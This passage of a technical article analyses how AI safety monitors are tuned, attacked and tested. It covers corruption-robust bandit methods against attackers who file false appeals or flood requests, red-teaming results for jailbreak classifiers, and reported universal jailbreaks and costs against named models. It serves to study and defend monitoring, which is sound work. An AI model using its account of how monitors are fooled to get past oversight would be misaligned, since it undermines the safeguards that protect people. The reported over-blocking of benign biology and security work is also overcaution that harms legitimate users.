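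Auer and Chiang proved that this weakness is unavoidable for any method whose regret on random losses grows as slowly as possible. Suppose a method's pseudo-regret on random losses grows more slowly than log²T. Then for any power of T with an exponent below 1, such as T^0.9, some oblivious adversary can cause regret of that order with a probability that shrinks more slowly than any chosen power of 1/T. An adaptive adversary can make even the expected regret grow almost in proportion to T, if regret in each run is measured against the setting that turned out best in that run.

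The proof starts with one setting looking slightly worse than the other and divides time into phases, each three times as long as the last. With a gap of 1/8, a method with logarithmic regret tries the worse setting only about 70 times per phase, ignoring constants, however long the phase is. The adversary picks a phase with few trials and makes that setting the better one from then on. Those few trials have a small chance of still making it look worse, in which case the method fails to detect the change for the whole phase. An adaptive adversary watches how often the method tries the improved setting and reverses the change if the method seems to have detected it. The method therefore can't build up negative regret to offset its bad runs.

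Tsallis-INF's bounds don't contradict this result, because they limit expected regret only against an oblivious adversary, and many of a monitor's attackers are adaptive. Against those attackers, the bounds limit only pseudo-regret. An operator who worries most about a single bad run could use EXP3.P from the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is of order √(KT log(K/δ)), even against an adaptive adversary. For δ = 0.1%, this is about 3,900 in the example, ignoring constants. However, the operator loses the logarithmic guarantee on benign traffic.

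## Learning from feedback that attackers have corrupted

Bandit methods such as Tsallis-INF choose a monitor's settings from the losses they observe, and attackers can alter some of those losses. For example, if the monitor rightly refuses someone's request for a poison, that person can appeal and claim the request was for schoolwork. If the operator then counts the refusal as wrongful, the setting in use at the time looks worse than it is. An attacker can also flood the service with harmless requests that one classifier mistakes for attacks, hoping the operator will retire that classifier. Corruption-robust guarantees are meant for feedback like this, which is mostly ordinary but partly controlled by attackers.

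### Measuring the corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, proposed a model for this mixture. One of their examples is click fraud, where bots repeatedly trigger an advertisement without clicking on it, so that it looks unpopular. In each round t, every setting i has a random loss ℓₜ(i). The attacker sees these losses, the past rounds and the probability of each setting, then replaces the losses with altered ones, ℓ′ₜ(i). Only then does the learner draw a setting and see its altered loss. The corruption level is

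C = Σₜ maxᵢ |ℓ′ₜ(i) − ℓₜ(i)|.

Suppose an operator has two settings, A with an average loss of 0.4 and B with 0.5. As before, there are a million rounds of 10,000 exchanges each, and a loss of 1 stands for 100 wrongful refusals. An attacker can cause one unit of corruption by filing at most 100 false appeals, or by sending at most 100 harmless requests that A refuses. A corruption level of 1,000 therefore requires at most 100,000 appeals or requests, only 0.1% of one day's traffic on a service with 100 million exchanges a day.

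### How early corruption removes the best setting

Active arm elimination is a standard method for random losses. It uses the settings in turn and permanently drops one when its average loss exceeds another's by more than a threshold, which might be 2√(log T/n) after n uses of each setting. Without an attack, and ignoring random variation, the method drops B after about 5,500 uses of each setting.

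Suppose an attacker sends enough harmless requests on each of A's turns to raise its loss to 1. A then looks worse than B by 0.5, and the method drops A after 222 uses of each setting, about an hour into the 100 days. The attack takes about 13,300 requests, a corruption level of 133. The method never tries A again, so it makes ten extra wrongful refusals in every remaining round, or about 10 million in total.

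An operator who knows an upper limit on C can add 2C/n to the margin for dropping a setting, which makes any attack within that limit unlikely to remove A. Lykouris and colleagues analyse this repair but point out that it delays dropping worse settings even when nobody attacks. With a limit of 1,000, the method needs about 34,000 uses of each setting to drop B, six times as many as before.

### A race between fast and slow layers

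The main algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues works without being given C. It runs about log₂T copies of active arm elimination, which is about 20 for a million rounds. Each copy, called a layer, keeps its own averages. Each round has four steps.

1. Pick layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and give any leftover probability to layer 1.
2. Use the setting that this layer has tried least, among those it has not dropped, and update this layer's averages.
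3. If one setting now looks clearly worse than another, drop it from this layer and from every faster layer.
4. If the layer in step 1 has no settings left, use one from the fastest layer that still has any.

Slow layers avoid most of the corruption because the attacker has to alter the losses before the learner randomly picks a layer. With C = 1,000, layer 10 handles about one round in 1,024, so it receives about one unit of corruption on average. It can receive more by chance, but Lykouris and colleagues prove that a layer used with probability 1/C receives more than ln(1/δ) + 3 units with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.1%, that threshold is just under 10 units. Each layer's margin includes a small allowance for corruption.

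Suppose an early attack has made the first nine layers drop setting A. They keep using setting B until layer 10 has enough evidence to drop it. When layer 10 drops B, the nine faster layers drop it too. They then have no settings left, so they use A, which layer 10 kept.

For K settings, the algorithm's regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants, at most

Σ [(KC·log(KT/δ) + log T)/Δᵢ]·log(KT/δ),

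where the sum runs over the worse settings and Δᵢ is each one's gap from the best. The bound for pseudo-regret has one logarithm fewer on the corruption term. In the example, it is about 4,900 for C = 10, ignoring constants. For C = 1,000 it is about 292,000, which is useless because always using B would cause a regret of only 100,000.

The algorithm is slow because its robust layers rarely run. Layer 10 would need about 11 million rounds to use each setting 5,500 times, which would take three years on this service. A faster layer might also withstand the attack, but the proof relies on layer 10.

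### Why some loss in proportion to C is unavoidable

Suppose one setting always has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, and an attacker makes them look identical for the first 1,000 rounds. The learner can't tell them apart, so it can do no better than choose at random, and its total loss over those rounds averages 500. Lykouris and colleagues use this example to show that when only the true losses count, a loss linear in C, the amount of corruption, is unavoidable even if the learner knows C in advance.

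They also prove a lower bound for regret on the altered losses, by adapting Auer and Chiang's argument about methods that rarely retry a setting that looks worse. The bound applies to any method whose pseudo-regret on clean data is of order log(T)/Δ, the best possible rate. The attacker makes the better setting look worse until a long period with few retries begins, and then stops. The regret is then at least of order C with constant probability.

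### Methods that never drop a setting

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) introduced BARBAR, an algorithm that reduces the damage from corrupted feedback. It divides time into epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. The number of times BARBAR tries a setting in an epoch is proportional to 1/Δ̂², where Δ̂ is how much worse than the best setting it looked in the previous epoch, so a setting that looks bad still gets some trials. Each epoch relies only on estimates from the one before, so early corruption has less and less influence.

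BARBAR's regret is of order KC + Σ log²(KT)/Δᵢ. Corruption now adds to the regret from learning instead of multiplying it, but the added term, KC, still grows with the number of settings, K. Gupta and colleagues show that an attacker can cause a regret of about (K − 1)C by making all the settings look equally good in one epoch, so that BARBAR tries each of them about C times in the next.

*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes the factor K from the corruption term by fixing the length of each epoch in advance. An attacker can no longer lengthen an epoch, and any spare rounds go to the setting that looked best in the previous epoch. With K = 20 settings and C = 1,000, the corruption term falls from 20,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants.

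Another approach adjusts the probabilities a little after each round. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, showed that the regret of one such method, SAMBA, is of order (K log T + C)/Δ. They call this asymptotically optimal, but with a gap Δ of 0.1, the corruption term C/Δ is ten times C. The operator also needs some idea of the gap in advance, because the guarantee doesn't hold if the step size is too large for the gap.

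### How a bound can grow only like √C

Zimmert and Seldin proved a bound for Tsallis-INF that seems to contradict the linear lower bounds. If there is a single best setting before corruption, the algorithm's pseudo-regret is of order

Σ log(T)/Δᵢ + √(C·Σ log(T)/Δᵢ).

For the two settings with losses of 0 and 1, this is about 130 when C is 1,000 and T is a million. But an attacker can make any method lose 500.

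This is because Zimmert and Seldin measure regret on the altered losses. During the attack, both settings have the same altered losses, so the learner has no regret on them whichever setting it uses. The loss of 500 appears only in the true losses. More generally, Gupta and colleagues explain that an algorithm for adversarial losses can do badly in honest rounds and offset this in corrupted rounds, where the truly best setting looks bad.

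Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, notes that regret on the true losses and regret on the altered losses differ by at most 2C. Tsallis-INF's regret on the true losses is therefore of order log(T)/Δ + C for two settings, which is consistent with the linear lower bound. Ito also proved that no method can achieve regret much below √C on the altered losses.

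The lower bound for methods that are optimal on clean data already uses altered losses, so it needs a different explanation. It applies to the regret of a single run, which is of order C with constant probability. Tsallis-INF's bound limits only pseudo-regret, which can be low even when some runs have high regret.

Whether to judge a monitor by the true losses or the altered ones depends on the attack. A false appeal changes only the operator's records, and refusing fake requests sent in a flood inconveniences only the attacker. In both cases the true losses matter, so the damage can grow in proportion to C. If a brief wave of real jailbreaks gets through, the altered losses are real harm, and the √C bound applies.

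The table gives the pseudo-regret bounds for settings A and B over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

| Source of bound | Order of regret | C = 0 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (2C + log T)·log(2T)/Δ | 2,000 | 292,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 2C + log²(2T)/Δ | 2,100 | 4,100 |
| Hu and Chen | C + log(T)·log(2T)/Δ | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | (C + 2 log T)/Δ | 280 | 10,300 |
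| Zimmert and Seldin, altered losses | log(T)/Δ + √(C·log(T)/Δ) | 140 | 510 |
| The same, true losses | up to 2C more | 140 | 2,500 |

*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) tightens the analysis of Tsallis-INF, reducing the 510 to about 310. The resulting bound remains useful even when C is almost proportional to T.

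Tsallis-INF compares even better once the constants are included. BARBAR's published version multiplies the number of trials by 1,024 and a logarithm. With δ = 0.1%, it would use A and B equally often for all million rounds, for a regret of about 50,000 even without an attack. Hu and Chen's version would use them equally often for about the first 650,000 rounds. With all its constants, Tsallis-INF's regret bound for C = 1,000 is about 2,000 on the altered losses, so at most 4,000 on the true ones. An operator with 100 days of traffic would probably do better with Tsallis-INF, although its guarantee covers only pseudo-regret, whereas Gupta and colleagues' guarantee holds with high probability.

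### Attackers who act after the decision

All these bounds assume that the attacker alters the losses before the learner draws a setting. But a false appeal comes after the decision, and the decision can reveal the setting. If A refuses a borderline prompt that B allows, anyone who sends that prompt learns which setting is in use. An attacker who appeals without knowing the setting makes both look worse and leaves the gap between them about the same, but one who knows when A is in use can appeal only then, which makes only A look worse.

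In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) explain why this is so damaging for algorithms like Tsallis-INF. These algorithms divide each loss by the probability of picking that setting, so one unit of false loss on a setting with a probability of 0.1% changes its estimated total by 1,000. An attacker who must act before the draw gains little from this on average, because the draw picks that setting only about once in 1,000 rounds, but an attacker who can wait for the draw can use the entire budget on those rounds.

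*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies such attackers. If the learner knows a limit on C, its regret can be of order K log(T)/Δ + KC, which is about 2,300 for A and B when C = 1,000. If the learner doesn't know a limit, the paper's bound is of order √(KT) + KC². The KC² term alone is then 2 million, far more than the regret of always using B.

Di and Gu consider linear bandits, where each setting has d features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. Their algorithm limits how much one observation can affect the estimates, even for settings the learner rarely uses. With high probability, its regret on the true rewards is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even if an adaptive adversary also chooses the true rewards. With ten features, 100 settings and C = 1,000, the two terms are about 6,800 and 10,000.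 The corruption term matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but the learner again has to know an upper bound on C.

Some knowledge of C seems necessary. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) discusses a 2022 result by He and colleagues for attackers who see the learner's choice. If a method that isn't given C has regret of at most R on every clean problem, an attacker can cause regret proportional to T with corruption of order R/d. A method with a lower R therefore takes less corruption to defeat. If R is 1,000 and d is 10, the attacker needs about 100 units of corruption, or 10,000 false appeals.

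### Settings that share information

In a linear bandit, trying one setting can give information about the others, so regret can be much lower than the smallest gap suggests. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) gives an algorithm from the same broad family as Tsallis-INF that benefits from this when losses are random and still has regret of order √T when they are adversarial. With corruption, the algorithm's regret includes a term in √C.

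Zhao and Tan also proved that shared information can't remove the effect of a small gap from the corruption term. In some problems where learning is easy but the smallest gap is Δ, an attacker can cause regret of order √(C/Δ), capped at order √T. With C = 1,000 and Δ = 0.01, √(C/Δ) is about 316, compared with 32 for √C. An attacker needs little corruption to hide a small gap, even when the learner gathers information easily. For some problems with infinitely many settings, such as a threshold that can take any value, no method can guarantee a corruption term of order √C.

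The best setting may also depend on the request. According to *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), earlier work achieved regret of order d√T + d^(3/2)·C without knowing the amount of corruption, C, when the features of requests are independent random draws. With ten features, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the terms are 10,000 and about 32,000. The paper extends this guarantee to requests that depend on the previous one, as messages in a conversation do. The attacker must still act before the learner chooses, and neither assumption about requests covers those an attacker writes.

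### When a real attack looks like corruption

The corruption model describes false feedback, whereas a jailbreak is a hostile request that can do real harm. In the injected-input model used for abstention, hostile requests arrive with correct labels. An operator who treats a lasting attack as corruption may choose the wrong setting.

Suppose attackers find a jailbreak that gets past A but not B, and it adds 0.2 to A's loss in every later round. This raises A's loss to 0.6, so B is now better, with a loss of 0.5. In the corruption model, A is still the best setting and the extra 0.2 is an alteration to resist, so a method that resisted it perfectly would keep using A and let the jailbreak through. An operator should therefore count confirmed misses in full and be sceptical only of unverified reports. Tsallis-INF's adversarial bound, which covers altered losses of any kind, suits the confirmed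 misses better than a bound in C.

If nobody reports the misses, A still appears to have a loss of 0.4. The feedback is wrong by 0.2 in every round, and no method can learn from it that B is better. A random audit can supply the missing evidence, but its results arrive late. Hu and Chen have a version of their algorithm for feedback that arrives in M batches. With ten batches over a million rounds, the corruption term is only about 2.9 times C, but the rest of the bound is about 99,000. With a gap of 0.1, that is almost the regret of always using B, so ten audits would guarantee very little.

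### A single catastrophic miss

Regret adds up losses, so a low total can include one disastrous miss. The simplest remedy is to give misses more weight, but this weakens the guarantees. Suppose one miss counted as much as 100,000 wrongful refusals, and the operator scaled the losses so that a miss had a loss of 1. The adversarial rate √(KT) would then be equivalent to about 141 million wrongful refusals, whereas always using B instead of A would add a loss equivalent to only 10 million.

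An operator can instead limit misses separately, for example by requiring that a monitor miss no more than 5% of a stream of test attacks. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) studies such constraints and counts only positive violations, so a week with a 1% miss rate can't cancel a week with 9%. It cites a 2009 theorem that no method can keep both regret and violations growing more slowly than T if an adversary can change the constraints arbitrarily.

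Their bounds depend on how much the constraints vary, which they also call C. If the operator sees every setting's result after each round, as in shadow mode with labels, regret and total violation are both of order √T + C. If the operator sees only the result of the setting in use, total violation is still of order √T + C, but regret rises to order √T + C√T. For a million rounds and C = 10, the two regret expressions are about 1,000 and 11,000.

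These constraints hold only in total across all rounds. Even with C = 0, the bound allows a total violation of about 1,000 over a million rounds, because the learner has to use settings to find out which are unsafe. Stradi and colleagues also assume that some mixture of settings satisfies every constraint by some margin in every round. If certain misses must never happen, the operator still has to exclude unsafe settings before live use.

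### Attackers who respond to the setting

Ordinary regret ignores how attackers would have reacted to a different setting. Policy regret includes that reaction, but the 2012 paper that introduced it proved that no bandit method can guarantee that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against an adversary with unlimited memory. An attacker who discovers a jailbreak while setting A is in use can keep and share it whatever setting is chosen later.

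If attackers respond only to recent events, the operator can keep each setting in place long enough for the losses to reflect most of their response. If attackers need a day to adapt, for example, a ten-day trial would give the operator nine days of data on how the setting performs against adapted attacks. However, the operator could run only ten such trials in 100 days, too few to detect small differences between settings.

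### Limiting each account's influence

An operator can also reduce C directly by limiting how much one account can affect the choice of settings. Without a limit, one account running a script could file the 100,000 false appeals that make up 1,000 units of corruption. If the operator counted at most one appeal per account per 100 days, the attacker would need 100,000 accounts. The operator could treat floods of harmless requests the same way, by counting only one refusal per account towards a setting's loss.

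Such a rule also gives the operator a limit on C, which methods for attackers who see the decision require. If an attacker could plausibly control 1,000 accounts, C would be at most 10. Wang and colleagues' bound for a known C would then be about 300 for A and B, ignoring constants.

Checking a random sample of appeals also helps. Reviewers could read 5% of them and count each appeal they uphold 20 times, as in a weighted audit. Reviewing 5% of the 100,000 false appeals would take about 170 hours at two minutes per appeal. If reviewers wrongly upheld 2% of the false appeals they read, the expected corruption would fall from 1,000 units to 20.

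Limiting how much each account's feedback counts disadvantages honest users whose work resembles misuse. A security researcher with 40 wrongful refusals would count the same as a customer with one, so a setting that served researchers badly could look better than it is. The operator could give verified researchers a higher limit, but attackers would then have more reason to take over their accounts.

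## Testing the monitor against people who try to beat it

Before an operator lets a bandit method choose among monitor settings, someone has to find out which settings miss serious attacks. Adaptive red-teaming, in which people revise their attacks after seeing the results, looks for these misses, while a shadow run on real traffic measures false positives. Both tests are necessary because a monitor that refuses everything would withstand any red team, and one that never flags anything would produce no false positives in a shadow run.

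### What a shadow run can measure

If serious misuse is as rare as one exchange in a million, the share of traffic that the monitor flags in a shadow run is almost exactly its false positive rate. Estimating a rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 770,000 exchanges, which a service handling 100 million exchanges a day collects in about 11 minutes. Anthropic's month-long shadow run also covered day-to-day changes in traffic, though holidays may change what people ask in December.

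A shadow run reveals little about what the monitor misses, because nobody labels the unflagged exchanges. The monitor also blocks nothing during the run, so attackers can't learn what it flags and adapt. The developer therefore has to commission attacks.

Testers should run those attacks against the whole system that customers will use. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks, and testers could easily miss such bugs if they tested only the classifier.

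### Old attacks and adaptive ones

The cheapest way to look for attacks the monitor misses is to replay known jailbreaks. This can show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. But the people who wrote those prompts were usually trying to beat a different system, so the results don't show what they would try against this one or how long they would need to beat it.

Developers can also unintentionally fit a monitor to a fixed collection. When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 old red-teaming exchanges, they used only exchanges from people whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. However, they chose the weights for combining two classifiers' scores by minimising attack success on those same exchanges, so the results for the combinations probably overstate their performance a little.

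Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. They tailored their attacks to each defence, using several kinds of automated search and an online competition with more than 500 people. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of attacks succeeded. Two defences that add instructions or markings to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

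These are worst-case figures. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, however much work it took. A defence that fails this test could still stop people with less skill or patience.

Other studies have found smaller gaps. According to *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that stops a fixed attack nearly every time fails in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate across defences rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some of this rise may come from the choice of test cases, because the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive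 ones on only 40, all from a subset already known to be vulnerable.

Google DeepMind's probes have a similar weakness. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of existing jailbreaks but 42.5% of the requests rewritten as stories. Their improvements more than halved the weighted error across all tests, but made little difference on the rewritten requests, where a simple linear probe missed 47.6%. They acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

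The researchers had first built an automated attacker that revised its prompts using feedback, but it was not significantly better than rewriting each request once. Feedback could still help attackers. Nasr and colleagues report that expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks, so the automated attacker may have made poor use of the feedback.

Comparisons between defences also require equally capable attackers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) assumes the same attacker capabilities for every attack it tests and gives each group of similar attacks the same number of queries. Without such limits, a defence could look stronger only because its testers stopped sooner.

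### Anthropic's red-teaming protocol

Anthropic pays outside participants to attack its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues gave the participants access to a model guarded by classifiers and eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight.

Language models graded the answers in four steps.

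1. A model without safeguards answers each question.
2. A language model turns these answers into a rubric, which lists the key pieces of information for each question.
3. Several calls to a language model check a participant's answer against the rubric.
4. The answer counts as harmful if it scores at least half as many points as the unguarded model's answer.

For example, if the unguarded model scored 20 points on a question, a participant's answer would need 10 to pass. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that passes on more than five of the eight questions. An attack that got complete answers to only five questions, or 45% of the detail on all eight, would not count as high-risk, although either might help someone build a weapon.

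The rubric makes the results depend less on one grader's opinion of what is harmful. It also excludes attacks that get past the monitor but leave the model too impaired to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had defeated their older classifiers. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

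Participants earned more for attacks that got answers to more questions, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. They also reported how long each attack took to develop.

### Results for four systems

Cunningham and colleagues used this protocol, with some changes, on four successive systems. The table gives the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, how many of them yielded answers to all eight questions, and the rate per 100,000 attempts. The 95% intervals assume that vulnerabilities occur independently and at a constant rate.

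| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight | Rate per 100,000 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) |

By the participants' own estimates, the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions from the first system took an average of 27 hours to find. The one such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the single vulnerability in the production system took 30.

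The count of zero universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade covers only the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. So more than half a million attempts by bounty participants failed to reveal a weakness that more skilled or better equipped people could find.

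Low pay may be part of the reason. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability. Even a full $35,000 reward for it would have averaged about $20 per hour across all participants. Experts who can earn much more elsewhere have little financial reason to take part, but a government or criminal group could pay them far more.

### How much the counts prove

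If the production system were no better than the first one, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. For independent rare events with an average of λ, the probability of seeing one or none is

e^(−λ)(1 + λ).

With λ = 3.7, the probability of one vulnerability or none is about 12%. It rises to about 15% after allowing for uncertainty in the first system's rate, which is estimated from only 13 vulnerabilities. At the two-stage cascade's rate, one or none would occur about 48% of the time, so the counts are almost no evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to beat.

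The evidence for reading whole exchanges, which all three later systems do, is somewhat better. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first system. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the later systems would occur 4% to 5% of the time. This is suggestive, but the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

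A convincing comparison would need far more attempts. Suppose the first system's rate were known exactly and a new system had half that rate. A test would need about 1.1 million attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

Even these calculations are too optimistic, because the attempts were not independent. Participants made 198,000 attempts on the production system in 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds. Many were probably small variations on the same idea, so the test included fewer distinct ideas than attempts.

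The number of attempts also depends on the monitor. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the programme for other purposes. A stricter classifier would bring more users above 5%, which would increase the number of attempts and lower the reported vulnerability rate even if attacks were no harder to find.

The test also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. It raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for attacks that answered fewer questions. Practice probably made attacks easier to find. The lower rewards may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that answered only six or seven questions, which would still have counted as high-risk. The guarded model changed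 too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the first system to Opus 4 for the next two and Sonnet 4.5 for the last. Nobody can tell from the published counts how much each change affected the results.

Discovery times are also hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system's fastest discovery took 30 hours, longer than any other system's. But that was its only discovery, and the fastest of 13 discoveries would tend to be quicker than a single one even if every vulnerability were equally hard to find. The 30 hours also exclude the time spent by people who found nothing. One vulnerability in 1,736 hours is a better measure of effort, although the 95% interval is wide enough to include one every 310 hours.

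The counts are better evidence of how hard the production system is to beat than of how much it improved. Even at the top of the production system's interval, people like these participants would need about 35,000 attempts to find each high-risk vulnerability. That is a serious obstacle for someone typing prompts by hand, but a much smaller one for someone with a script and many accounts.

### What outside testers found

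Government testers have usually broken safeguards that bounty participants could not. AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to break those of another released six months later. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

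Robustness also varies with the kind of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the work needed for a jailbreak at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have put much of their effort into preventing biological misuse, so a result there shouldn't be taken as typical of the whole system.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. The American think tank CNAS (2026) reports that in April AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS also cites Anthropic's report that AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer work by AI agents within days.

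The nonprofit FAR.AI ran a much broader test of fixed attacks in the summer of 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 mostly public techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an experienced red-teamer selected. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five domains. The cost in the table is their estimate of what an attacker with their tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

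| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The differences between models are far too large to be due to chance. Expertise also mattered. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random attacks.

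Some attacks may still work where the test found none, and FAR.AI's summary describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Finding no successful attacks in 1,000 random attempts gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the share that would work. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000.

Grading errors probably made all the models look somewhat safer. People checked 600 responses and found that the automated grader had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the grader missed the same share of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. A stricter grader could also make models look safer. Franco (2026), who tested Fable 5 and another Anthropic model on 7,826 harmful requests,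 counted a success only if at least two of three judge models confirmed it. This removes false successes but also discards borderline ones.

Timm and colleagues also left out all attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which would have cost too much to run at this scale. That may explain why they found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June, although AISI had found one in April. OpenAI may also have fixed the weakness in between. The results for Fable 5 are even less comparable, because Anthropic added a new system for blocking jailbreaks in June after Amazon reportedly found a bypass, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

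### Questions to ask about a robustness claim

A claim that a monitor resists attack means little without answers to six questions.

- What did the attackers know? Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who see its output scores and those who see only its answers. They assume that attackers know how the defence works, as computer security researchers usually do. This is realistic for Anthropic's classifiers, since the company has published their design.
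- What feedback did they get? Fixed attacks use none. Bounty participants can revise an attack after every refusal, whereas a public service might suspend their accounts first.
- How much effort did they make? The total should include the hours of people who failed, and the report should state their expertise, pay and tools.
- How many tries did they have? A hundred thousand variations on one idea are a weaker test than the same number spread over many people and approaches.
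- Which harms did the test cover? Timm and colleagues' expert attacks included 10 that were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains. Anthropic also points out that there is no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, so two results with the same label may differ greatly in danger.
- What was the false positive rate at the same threshold? One of Kramár and colleagues' probes missed only 3.9% of the requests rewritten as stories, the best result of any classifier they tested. At that threshold, it also flagged 44% of long benign prompts.

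## Running the monitor and repairing it after a bypass

Red-teaming before release finds only some of a monitor's weaknesses. Once the monitor is live, attackers look for the rest, and honest users complain about false alarms. Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented case. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic launched it, withdrew it after a bypass, brought it back with a stricter monitor, and then reduced interruptions twice.

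### A cautious launch

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions that Anthropic gave to a small group of security organisations. Classifiers on Fable 5 look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. When a classifier flags something, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead and the user gets a notice.

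Anthropic said in its launch post that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model quickly, and that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. The company's earlier monitor flagged 0.05% of traffic, so it would have interrupted about 0.5% of sessions if each had ten exchanges. The new classifiers may therefore have interrupted up to ten times as many sessions, though they also covered more subjects. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the 5% includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a wrongful fallback is at most 5%.

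The average also covers large differences between users. Anthropic later said that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist could have met a fallback in nearly every session and a novelist in none. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of benign uses that its classifiers should allow. The list includes incident response and log analysis, so at least some of these cases were false positives by the company's own definition.

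Falling back to a weaker model does less harm to an honest user than refusing, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. But an attacker gets that answer too, so the fallback is only as safe as the weaker model and its safeguards.

### Hidden and visible safeguards

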